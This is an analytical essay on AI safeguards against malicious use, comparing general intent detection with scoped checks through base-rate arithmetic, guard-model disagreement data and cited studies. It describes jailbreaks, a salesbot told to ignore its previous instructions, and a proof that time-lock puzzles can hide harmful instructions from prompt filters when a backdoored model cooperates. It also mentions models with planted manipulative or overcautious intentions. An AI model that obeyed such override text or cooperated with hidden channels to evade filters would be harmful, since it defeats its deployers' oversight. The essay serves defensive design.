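# General and use-case-specific safeguards against malicious use of AI, and what each requires of intent detection

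## What intent detection is and what restricting a use case changes

A safeguard against malicious use is any mechanism that keeps an AI system from helping someone do harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or putting a separate filter in front of it. Some safeguards are general, meant to work for any request in any product, while others are scoped to one product with a stated purpose, such as an airline's booking assistant. Intent detection is the attempt to infer from a request and its context what the person wants the answer for. General safeguards usually depend on some form of it, but scoped safeguards can often work without it.

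Two parties can install safeguards. The developer makes the model, and the deployer builds a product on it for particular users. For example, a shop that puts a customer-service chatbot on its website is a deployer, and the company that made the chatbot's model is the developer. AI companies use other words for deployers in their public descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses "developer" for the customers who build on the company's programming interface, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses "operators" for the same group.

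### One request in three places

Someone might ask an AI model for a short script that lists the open ports on a range of network addresses. A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections, so the list shows which services on each machine other computers can reach. Administrators use such scripts to find services left running by mistake, and intruders use the same scripts to look for a way in.

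A general assistant that receives the request can't tell from it who owns the addresses, so it has to infer the purpose from the wording or presume one. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), the assistant should assume positive intent when a request is ambiguous, outside a list of prohibitions. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that mainly concerns other matters.) This policy lets the assistant act without knowing the intent. It is probably sensible for a port script, but it also benefits an intruder whose wording doesn't reveal malice.

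The airline's booking assistant can decline the same request without working out whether the user is a security engineer or an intruder, because booking a flight does not involve scanning a network.

The third setting is a company's internal IT tool. Port scans are part of the job there, so the topic of a request doesn't show whether it is malicious. But the company has a list of the address ranges it owns, and a few lines of software can check the requested range against it. If the range is on the list, the tool helps; if not, it declines or passes the request to a person. The three systems require very different amounts of information about the world, and the IT tool requires only this list.

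### Purpose, and how little of it a request shows

Malicious intent is the requester's purpose of using the system's help to cause harm, and people who label requests have difficulty seeing that purpose. The annotation codebook in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals and other guardrails, defines a malicious request by its harmful purpose, judged from all available context, even if the request looks innocent. But the codebook then lists kinds of request that count as malicious based on their content, which is easier for annotators to see. One is a request for private information, such as an individual's address. Read literally, this includes a request for an address to send a wedding invitation.

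*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes one example of automated intent detection. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what its training should make it refuse.) A component called the User Intent Analyzer reads each query before the main model does, along with the whole conversation so far, since a harmful aim may emerge only over several turns. It is instructed to identify the requester's real intent, even when they fake a benign one. It decides by vote. If neither side leads by at least two votes, the query goes back for another round along with the competing reasons. If the final verdict is "malicious", the system automatically refuses the query.

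Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that an adversary can easily fabricate any context that a system infers from the request itself. An adversary who wants the port script only has to write, "I'm the administrator of this network."

The port script is a dual-use request, one whose answer can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for removing selected knowledge from language models, includes a similar request, a question about how to bypass computer firewalls, which can come from an attacker or from someone who wants to know how networks stay safe. *Blind Refusal* (2026), on models that refuse to help people get round unjust rules, counts knowledge as dual-use only if it has serious potential for harm and someone could take it from a helpful answer and misuse it in a completely different setting. The port script meets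 the second condition because it runs on any range of addresses, but it probably doesn't meet the first, since a list of open ports is only a first step towards a break-in.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a test set built on this ambiguity. A language model worded each of 115 tasks as a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request, keeping the subject, level of detail and complexity as constant as possible to isolate intent. The benign version of the port script request would add "I look after these office machines and want to see what they expose", the dual-use version would be the bare request, and the malicious version would add "I want to get into my old employer's network". The right responses are full help, limited help and refusal, respectively. The malicious version must show its purpose in the wording, because otherwise the four people who checked the set could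 not have recognised it as malicious. A real intruder would send one of the other two versions. The test therefore measures whether a model responds properly to a purpose that the text reveals, which is easier than detecting a hidden one.

Many products do this sorting with a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or not. The widely used Llama Guard labels them safe or unsafe, and neither label fits the port script well. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six general-purpose language models a third label, dual-use, and had them sort 300 requests that involved automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled about 14% of the requests dual-use, and Gemma 3 labeled about 59%. A third label gives ambiguous requests a category,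 but models can still disagree about which requests belong in it.

### Scope, and who states it

A product's scope is the set of tasks, subjects, users and actions that its deployer wants it to serve. An off-scope request falls outside that set, whether or not anything is wrong with it. The idea predates the current generation of chatbots. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi et al., 2023) covers out-of-scope detection that helps a virtual assistant respond gracefully to queries it cannot understand. Products that run on large language models have the reverse problem, because they can do more than the deployer wants. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo et al., 2024) describes shopping bots that give coding advice because the underlying model can write code and nothing stops it. The deployer has to add the limit afterwards. The paper calls this "scoping", which means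 that the model answers relevant queries and refuses all others, including harmless ones.

The simplest way to add the limit is to write it into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's messages. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) contains thorough examples for 21 imaginary assistants. Each prompt sets out the assistant's primary role and its allowed and forbidden behaviours. It also includes rules for resisting users who try to override the instructions, a stock reply for off-scope queries, and some worked examples.

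A deployer who writes less than that leaves the rest to the developer's defaults. OpenAI's example is a recipe app whose instructions mention only recipes and culinary advice. If a user asks for the latest sports news, the assistant should decline, because the question goes against the spirit of the instructions. Anthropic's default is broader. Under a passage that the AI blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude can typically help with a general coding question even when it is deployed as customer service for a software product, since the operator would probably want it to. thezvi doubts that a company paying for customer service also wants to pay for generic programming help, though he grants that the company had the chance to say so.

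The two examples do not directly conflict, because coding is closer to software support than sport is to cooking. But they show that leaving the scope unstated makes guesswork necessary again. The guess is now about what the deployer wants, and the deployer can settle it with a line of text.

### Two questions that come apart

Intent detection tries to determine whether a person means to cause harm, while a scope check determines whether a request falls within the application's purpose. An intruder who asks a travel-booking assistant for a port-scanning script fails both checks, and a traveller who asks it to change a seat passes both. Requests that pass one check and fail the other matter more for the design of a safeguard.

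Many harmless requests fall outside a chatbot's scope. In *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), which describes a dataset for training chatbots to stay on topic, a customer who has just booked a flight asks the bot how to get a pilot's license. The *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), a support system for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive, uses a quick call to a language model to sort each message as on-topic or off-topic before searching its documentation. It declines sales pitches, vendor registrations and job applications, and the filter doesn't need to judge whether the sender means harm. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines an off-topic prompt as one irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, a definition that doesn't refer to harm.

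Lei and colleagues argue that turning away a would-be pilot is a matter of safety. They use the term "operational safety" for a model's ability to accept the queries that fit its purpose and refuse the rest. In their view, an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless query is out of control and may have other weak guardrails too. The inference about other guardrails is an assumption, since a bot that chats about football may still refuse to hand out customer records. The connection is more direct for the port script, because a booking assistant that answers any query will answer that request too.

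A scope check misses the opposite case, a request that is in scope but malicious. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user tells a car salesbot to ignore its previous instructions and sell him a car for $1. The bot is there to sell cars, so a filter that checks only the subject lets the message through. A worse case for the IT tool is an employee who plans to steal data and asks for a scan of the company's own servers, because the subject, the user and the addresses are all within scope. Restricting the use case reduces the number of people who could make this request, which helps somewhat, but the intent of those people is as uncertain as it was with the general assistant.

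### Subjects, users, actions and outputs

"Restricting the use case" can mean narrowing any of four things, and they stop different requests.

The most familiar kind of restriction limits a model to certain subjects or tasks. One of the system prompts that Yunis and colleagues tested limits a model to sentiment analysis, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. If asked to summarise a news article, the model should reply that it cannot answer. This kind of restriction blocks the request for the port script at the airline but not at the IT tool.

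A deployer can also narrow who gets an answer. Wybitul proposes verified access, in which users prove an institutional affiliation before they receive help in high-risk fields. In his example, a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise might need to be affiliated with a recognised research facility. An internal IT tool already restricts its users if only employees can log in. Affiliation is much harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt, but it is evidence of who someone is, and their purpose can be inferred from that only with some probability.

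Restrictions on actions limit what the system can do beyond producing text. For assistants that act on a user's behalf, the *Model Spec* suggests a written record of the tools they may use, the latest time they may act and the most they may spend. It cites the principle of least privilege, the rule in software security that a program gets only the access its task requires. If the sales software rejects any price below the catalogue's, a customer cannot buy a car for $1, even if the salesbot agrees to it. The IT tool's address check is effective only if the tool runs the scan itself and returns the list. If it hands over a script instead, the check covers only the range in the request, and the employee can change one line to scan other addresses.

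Outputs are the last of the four. Some of OpenAI's customers pass the model's output straight to another program, which typically requires a precise format. A booking assistant that can return only a flight number, a date and a price cannot return a script. Wybitul proposes restricting outputs by content instead. A classifier would assign the model's answers to risk categories such as advanced virology, and only users verified for a category would receive its answers. The proposal therefore restricts both users and outputs, but everyday answers need no verification.

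### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A safeguard can fail in two ways. A false positive is a legitimate request that it blocks, such as the administrator's request for a port script when an over-cautious general assistant refuses it. A false negative is a request that it should block but allows, such as the intruder's. Making the same detector stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

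Whether a refusal counts as an error depends on what the safeguard is meant to check. If the booking assistant turns away a security engineer, the refusal is a false positive for a malice detector but correct for a scope check. Part of the advantage of scoped safeguards comes from this difference in what counts as an error. The engineer still has no script and must ask elsewhere, so whichever product does serve him has to make the hard decision about his intent. Scope checks also make errors. If a passenger asks why the airline's app fails behind an office firewall, a crude filter may block this legitimate customer-service question because of its vocabulary. Qian and colleagues describe this kind of overlap, where an unsupported topic resembles a supported one, as especially hard to classify.

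How much the errors matter also depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are of the kind the safeguard is meant to find. Intruders are presumably a small minority of the people who ask a general assistant for a port script, though nobody can count them. When the base rate is that low, even a detector that seldom errs can flag more administrators than intruders. The booking assistant does not face this problem. Intruders may be just as rare among the people who ask it for a port script, but practically every such request is off-scope, and the airline loses no bookings by declining them all.

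## Why detecting malice in any request is hard

Suppose an administrator and an intruder both send a general assistant the same request: "Write a script that lists the open ports on these addresses." A detector that receives only this text must either block both people or allow both. More training data or a larger model would not help, because the text does not contain the fact that distinguishes them.

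### The smallest possible error

Let p be the probability that someone who sends a request with text x is malicious, or P(malicious | x). A detector that blocks x is wrong about every legitimate sender, so its error rate on x is 1 − p. A detector that allows x is wrong about every malicious sender, so its error rate is p. A detector that blocks x at random with probability q has an error rate of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is never below the smaller of the other two. No detector can therefore have an error rate on x below min(p, 1 − p).

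Suppose 1,000 people send the bare request for a port script and 20 of them are intruders. Then p is 2%, and the minimum error is also 2%. The detector reaches this minimum by serving everyone, so it stops none of the intruders despite its low error rate.

The minimum error for a text is zero when only malicious people or only legitimate people send it. Hardly any administrator would write "I want to get into my old employer's network", so a detector can block that sentence with little risk of error. The minimum matters mainly for dual-use requests, which both groups send. Intruders can usually word their requests as an administrator might, so a detector that relies on wording will mostly catch people who are careless or don't expect a check.

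### What context adds

Context can change p. The detector can then use P(malicious | x, c), where c is whatever it receives along with the text, such as the earlier conversation or the account that the request comes from. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of malice given x and c = odds of malice given x × P(c | malicious, x) / P(c | legitimate, x)

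The last factor compares how often the two groups supply the context. If 60% of the administrators add "I look after this network" and 60% of the intruders add the same, the factor is 1 and p stays at 2%. This illustrates Wybitul's objection that an adversary can easily fabricate context. If intruders add the sentence more often than administrators do, it is evidence that its writer is an intruder.

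An account is harder to fabricate. Suppose the assistant can check whether the sender has logged in through the company that owns the addresses. 90% of the legitimate senders pass, as do the 10% of intruders who have stolen a password. Of the 1,000 people, 884 pass, and 2 of these are intruders, so p falls to about 0.2%. Of the 116 who fail, 18 are intruders, so p rises to about 16%.

This check doesn't lower the minimum error. Legitimate senders are still the majority in both groups, so the detector with the fewest errors still approves everyone and is wrong about 20 people. The check helps only when one kind of error is worse than the other.

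### When blocking is worth its cost

Let B be the loss from blocking a legitimate request and H the harm from serving a malicious one. Blocking x costs (1 − p)B on average, because only the legitimate senders lose anything by it, and serving x costs pH. Blocking is therefore the better choice when pH > (1 − p)B. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(B + H) > B, and so the rule is:

block if p > B / (B + H)

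H includes only the harm a refusal would have prevented. If an intruder can find a port-scanning script elsewhere within a minute, H is small, even if they do a lot of damage later. B includes the user's lost time and any business the deployer loses.

If H is 20 times B for the same 1,000 senders, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Without the login check, p is 2%, which is below the threshold, so the assistant should serve everyone. Counting B as one unit, the 20 intruders cause a loss of 20 units each, or 400 in total. With the check, the assistant should serve the 884 people who pass and block the 116 who fail. It then turns away 98 legitimate people at 1 unit each and serves 2 intruders at 20 units each, for a total loss of 138 units. The check increases the number of errors from 20 to 100 but reduces the loss by about two-thirds.

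Restricting the use case mostly lowers B. When the airline's booking assistant refuses to write a port script, the airline loses nothing, and a security engineer loses only the moment it took to ask. If B falls to a hundredth of a unit and H stays at 20, the threshold drops to about 0.05%, or one malicious sender in 2,000. If B is zero, the airline should block the request whenever there is any chance of malice, so it doesn't need to estimate p. Restricting the use case doesn't make the assistant better at recognising intruders. The value of p may still be 2%, and the script is as useful to an intruder as one from anywhere else.

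Restricting a product to one use lowers B only for requests that the product doesn't need to serve. The company's internal IT tool supports work that includes port scans, so B is at least as high there as at a general assistant, though the tool's login requirement does lower p. At the airline, a person who asks to change a booking may be trying to take over someone else's ticket. The assistant exists to change bookings, so B is high and the restriction doesn't make this decision easier.

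A general assistant can also have a very low threshold for refusal when H is enormous. If helping one malicious person does a million times as much harm as one wrong refusal, the threshold is about one in a million, and the developer should refuse nearly everyone who asks. This is probably a good way to understand the flat prohibitions in documents such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. For a few subjects, H is so large that no plausible estimate of the user's intent would change the decision. Researchers with good reasons to ask then bear the loss, which can be considerable.

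### Who can estimate p

For most requests to a general assistant, neither B nor H is extreme, so the decision depends on p, which a developer has to estimate. One way to do this is to have a language model judge the intent behind each request.

The sorting experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues gives some idea of how much such judgments vary. Six judges were told to label a request benign or malicious only if the user's intent was definitely one or the other, and many of the 300 requests for advice or decisions were hard to classify. In one, the user asked whether a named man qualified for a credit card and gave his salary, bank balance and credit history. This request might come from a loan officer or from someone with no legitimate reason to look into the man's finances.

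Llama 3.3 labeled about 81% of these requests benign, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 45%, and Gemma 3 only about 13%. Llama and Gemma must therefore have disagreed on at least two-thirds of the requests. The other possible labels were dual-use and malicious. Command-A, a Cohere model, labeled about 1% of the requests malicious, while Gemini and Gemma each labeled more than a quarter malicious. A developer who used one of these models to refuse malicious requests could end up refusing almost none of them or more than a quarter, depending on the model, and might not notice.

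The judges differed much less on 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. Each called at most about 7% of these benign, and three called none benign. This fits the minimum-error argument, since people who ask for help with violence often state their purpose. But the share the judges labeled dual-use still ranged from about 6% to about 35%.

These results show that the judges are inconsistent, but not which judge is right, because nobody knows who would have sent the requests. The disagreement may also be partly about the word "definitely", since two judges with the same estimate of p could set different thresholds for it. The requests came from a safety benchmark, so the shares are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

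The researchers translated the advice requests into five languages, and the guard model Llama Guard 4 labelled about 71% of them safe in French but only about 30% in Hindi. Translating a request doesn't change its purpose, so the model must have changed its verdict on at least 40% of the requests for reasons unrelated to purpose. The general-purpose judges' verdicts varied less between languages.

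Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by training a model to judge the safety of an answer instead of the asker's intent, but people also disagree about which answers are safe. When the same six judges assessed answers to the English advice requests, their agreement was no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their labels still matched about 74% of the time because most of the judges called most answers safe. For the requests about violence, alpha was 0.60.

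### Rare malice and frequent false alarms

Two hypothetical products, each receiving 1,000,000 requests, show how much a low base rate matters. The first is a general assistant that receives 100 malicious requests. Its detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. The second is a scoped product, and 5% of its requests are off-scope. Its filter catches 95% of those and also wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

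| | Malice detector | Off-scope filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it should flag | 100 | 50,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 47,500 |
| Misses | 1 | 2,500 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 1% | about 83% |

The off-scope filter misses a larger share of its targets than the malice detector and has the same false-positive rate, but its alarms are correct far more often. This is entirely because off-scope requests are much more common than malicious ones. For its alarms to be correct as often, the malice detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50,000.

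The scope filter doesn't detect malice, since most people who send off-scope requests mean no harm. If the scoped product also receives 100 malicious requests and they are all off-scope, the filter stops about 95 of them. If they are all in scope, such as attempts to rebook strangers' flights, it stops about one, by wrongly flagging it as off-scope. Although a high share of the filter's alarms are correct, it also turns away 9,500 people with legitimate in-scope requests, nearly as many as the malice detector does.

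The malice detector can still be useful even though few of its alarms are correct. An alarm raises the chance that a request is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Since there are 101 false alarms for each correct one, refusing every flagged request is worthwhile under the blocking rule if H is more than 101 times B. That condition may well hold for help with a biological weapon, but it is much harder to defend for a port script.

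Computer security ran into this problem with intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network or its machines for signs of an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) first illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

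He then imagines a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of the intrusions, that figure drops to about 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks. He describes his frequencies as subjective assumptions, but the conclusion holds for any site where intrusions are this rare.

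Axelsson worried most about the security officer who has to investigate the alarms. Research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. An AI product that refuses flagged requests automatically has no such officer, so false alarms instead affect the users whose legitimate requests are refused. His worry applies more directly when a developer's staff review flagged accounts before closing them.

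*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive for a company because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Even with a good detector, a user who sets off an alarm may be more likely to be an ordinary user than a hacker.

Newer detectors built on language models face the same arithmetic. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether language models could find hidden intentions in the answers of other models, such as covert advertising or emotional manipulation. These are intentions built into a model, so the study doesn't measure how well anyone can detect a malicious user. Its calculation of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, applies to both problems:

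precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Here π is the base rate, TPR is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and FPR is the false-positive rate. In one category, excessive caution presented as safety, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases, and 82% of its alarms were correct. But half of the test examples were real cases. With the same error rates and a base rate of 5%, the formula shows that about 19% of its alarms would be correct. At 1 in 10,000, the base rate in the invented example above, about 0.05% would be correct.

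The test was easier than the real task in one important way, because the researchers had planted the intentions themselves and so knew which answers contained one, subject to a check by human annotators. A developer measuring a detector of malicious users has no comparable list of who was malicious.

### Why learned intrusion detectors were rarely deployed

The two main kinds of network attack detector are misuse detectors, which search for patterns of known attacks, and anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Anomaly detectors might find attacks that nobody has described. But *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) found hardly any detectors built on machine learning in real-world use, despite more than two decades of research. Operators used Snort, which relies mainly on written descriptions of known attacks.

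Sommer and Paxson start with spam filtering, the kind of problem that machine learning handles well. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then decides which group a new message resembles. An anomaly detector has examples of only one group, normal activity, so it has to assume that everything else is suspicious. They call this a closed-world assumption, and say it can work well if the model of normal activity is very precise or if mistakes do little harm.

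Network traffic rarely meets either condition. Sessions vary enormously, and measurements of one office network showed bursts of activity at every time scale from hundredths of a second to many minutes. Averaging over a longer period therefore doesn't smooth out normal traffic. A false alarm also uses up an analyst's time, and a missed attack may do serious damage.

Sommer and Paxson give four further reasons, and they carry over to the detection of malicious requests fairly well:

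- An anomaly needs interpretation. A strange session may be an attack or a new piece of office software, just as a strange question may come from an intruder or a novelist.
- It is hard to find suitable training data. A collection of requests that people have labelled malicious contains the purposes that showed in the wording.
- Evaluation suffers from the same gap, because a test can count only the attacks that someone has identified.
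- Attackers adapt. They can study the detector and make their activity look normal, which a disease or a blurred letter on a scanned page doesn't do.

The requests that reach a general assistant are probably at least as varied as network traffic. People ask it about medieval farming, tax law and their neighbour's dog, so unusual questions are normal. A booking assistant comes much closer to meeting the two conditions for a closed-world assumption. Its designers can describe most of what passengers need, and if it wrongly declines a question, the passenger can usually turn to a person. A scope check therefore relies on the same assumption that failed for anomaly detectors, but in a setting that suits it better.

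Sommer and Paxson advise designers to narrow the range of activity that a detector has to find. A detector for one kind of attack has a clearer target, and its designers can learn which harmless activity resembles that attack. For example, a company could look only for computers that contact hundreds of ports on its servers within a minute, and make an exception for its own security team.

Experiments by Srivastav and colleagues, which again concern intentions in models' answers, support this advice. The researchers told each judge to look for one named category of manipulation, for any of ten defined categories, or for manipulation in general. The table gives each judge's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught and has a maximum of 1.

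| Judge | One named category | Ten definitions | No definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

o3 missed 22% of the cases when given one named category and 52% when given no definitions. GPT-4.1's false-positive rate rose from 10% to 29% when it received all ten definitions, perhaps because a longer list offers more ways for a harmless answer to look suspicious. The newer GPT-5.4 did not score higher than GPT-4.1 under any of the instructions. Later models may do better, but the judges already had favourable conditions in this test, because the manipulation was overt and fitted into a single answer.

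### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

The minimum-error argument concerns requests with identical text. A filter can also fail on texts that differ, if finding the difference takes too much computation. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen with a filter that checks prompts before they reach a language model. The filter is meant to stop prompts that lead to harmful answers, whatever the sender's purpose. It has to run much faster than the model, and its makers can query the model but can't inspect its internals.

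Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle lets someone quickly encrypt a message that others can read only after a long calculation. The best-known version uses the product n of two large secret prime numbers. The key to the message is r^(2^t) mod n, where r is a random number and t sets the length of the calculation. Without the primes, the only known way to compute the key is to start with r and square repeatedly, t times in a row, and extra computers don't speed this up. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to reduce the exponent 2^t to a much smaller one, which gives the same key in a few steps.

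The attack uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction inside an ordinary-looking prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts the instruction with the puzzle's key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like a string of random bits.
2. He takes a simple language model that writes innocent prompts. Such a model normally uses random numbers to choose each next word from a set of likely words. He uses his string in place of the random numbers, and the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
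3. The target model works backwards from the words to the string, performs the t squarings, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

A filter that doesn't have time to do the squarings can't tell this prompt from an innocent one. The theorem is that for any generator of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist an attacker and a model such that every filter much faster than the model fails in this way. It assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

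Two related theorems cover slower filters, including ones that take longer to run than the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key that the filter may also have, and the proof assumes secure public-key encryption. Both theorems require a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example because someone has built a back door into it.

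Checking the model's answers instead of the prompts doesn't remove the problem in theory. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm under which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. The standard is unusual, though, because it counts an answer as harmful if a certain message is hidden in it behind a time-lock puzzle. Another theorem, about filters that may rewrite prompts before passing them on, depends on watermarks that survive the rewriting.

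None of this shows that every practical filter fails. The theorems prove that certain models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary commercial assistant doesn't search its prompts for hidden random bits and then perform repeated squaring. Given the attacker's prompt, it would answer the innocent question. The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that use about as much computation as the model. If the hidden instruction leads to a plainly harmful answer, such as directions for building a bomb, a filter on the answers can still catch it. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

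They nevertheless present their results as a warning and point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked artificial. In a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, for example, someone used a supposedly theoretical flaw to steal more than $60 million. They conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters outside the model. This is convincing if safety means a guarantee that covers every possible model, including one with a back door. But an outside filter might still stop many of the harmful requests that people actually send, which experiments would have to test.

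The main theorem also depends on how varied the innocent prompts are. An attacker needs many possible prompts to hide a secret message among. Free text provides them, even in an airline's booking assistant, but a form that accepts only two airports and a date has far fewer possible inputs and leaves very little room for a hidden instruction.

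## What a detector has to know about the world

A safeguard that judges a request by its consequences needs a world model, a representation of how things work that lets it predict what an answer will lead to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. A weather forecaster's model, for example, can ignore traffic. But a general safeguard is meant to prevent harm from any request, so almost any fact might matter to it.

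### The facts behind the port script

Whether to help with a port-scanning script depends on who is asking, who owns the addresses it scans, what the script enables, and what happens after someone runs it.

A general assistant has little evidence about the first two beyond the user's words and perhaps an account name. It could look up which organisation holds a public internet address, because registries publish this. But many requests will contain private addresses, such as those that begin with 192.168, and countless homes and offices use the same ones. Companies also hire outside specialists to scan their networks, so a legitimate user may not belong to the organisation that owns the network. To recognise such a specialist, the assistant would have to know about the specialist's contract with the company.

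The assistant can probably identify what the script enables, since a model that can write it was trained on a great deal of text about networks. What happens next is much harder to predict because it depends on the user's purpose and skill, the network's defences, and whether the user would have found the same script elsewhere. A more capable model may predict the technical part better, but it still can't account for the contract unless someone supplies that fact, which is the minimum-error problem again.

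The airline's booking assistant needs none of the four facts, only the fact that scanning a network isn't part of booking a flight.

The company's internal IT tool can get by with two records, a list of the addresses the company owns and a record of which employees may scan which of them. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The employee logs in, which identifies the account.
2. The tool looks up the ranges that this account may scan.
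3. It compares the requested range with the permitted ranges and with the list of company addresses. If any address is missing from either, it declines.
4. It runs the scan itself and returns the open ports.

The rule allows a scan when the requested range R lies entirely within both the company's addresses A and the addresses P(u) that user u may scan.

| Fact | General assistant | Booking assistant | IT tool |
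|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A guess from the conversation | Irrelevant | The login |
| Who owns the addresses | A registry at best | Irrelevant | The address list |
| What the script enables | General knowledge of networks | Irrelevant | The company's earlier decision to allow scans |
| What happens next | A theory of the user's purposes | Irrelevant | No check |

The permission record still relies on a judgment about a person, which a manager made when granting the permission. The manager had much more to go on than the wording of one request, because they could interview the employee and check references. They could also withdraw the permission later. The tool only looks up the result, so the method doesn't transfer easily to a general assistant, which mostly serves strangers whom nobody has assessed.

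The tool checks nothing about what happens next, so it still can't stop the employee who plans to steal data.

### What an agent with long-range goals must learn

A mathematical result supports the idea that broader abilities require more knowledge of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour encodes a world model, even if nobody designed it to have one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal model, because an agent can simply react to the world as it finds it. The proof rules this out for agents with such a wide range of goals.

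The setting is an environment with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses one of at least two actions, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. The agent can get from any state to any other, given enough steps. A world model here is only an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the lift and then the fourth floor, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent meets the following condition, called a regret bound, for every goal of depth n or less:

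P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

The failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent. An agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one. The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent can work out each probability P with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot presses a lift button that works with some unknown probability. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways: it can turn left and then have the button work on at most 30 of the next 100 presses, or turn right and then have it work on more than 30. A competent robot chooses the more likely option, so a right turn shows that it acts as if the probability is above roughly 30%. The experimenter repeats the test with other thresholds, and the threshold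 at which the robot changes direction gives an estimate of the probability. More presses make the estimate more precise, which is why the error falls as goals get deeper.

The table gives the largest possible error for an event with a true probability of 50%.

| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 points | 7 points | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 32 points | 10 points | 3 points |
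| 0.9 | no useful limit | 22 points | 7 points |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must encode a fairly accurate model of its environment if its goals require enough steps. In experiments, Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that badly violated the theorem's assumption about competence.

The formula allows much larger relative errors for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can reach about 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the probability, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens.

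At a depth of 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit. A second theorem confirms that this isn't just a gap in the proof. Even a perfect agent's choices can contain no useful information about the size of the probabilities if its goals concern only the next step. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but a ranking of actions doesn't show how likely any of them is to work.

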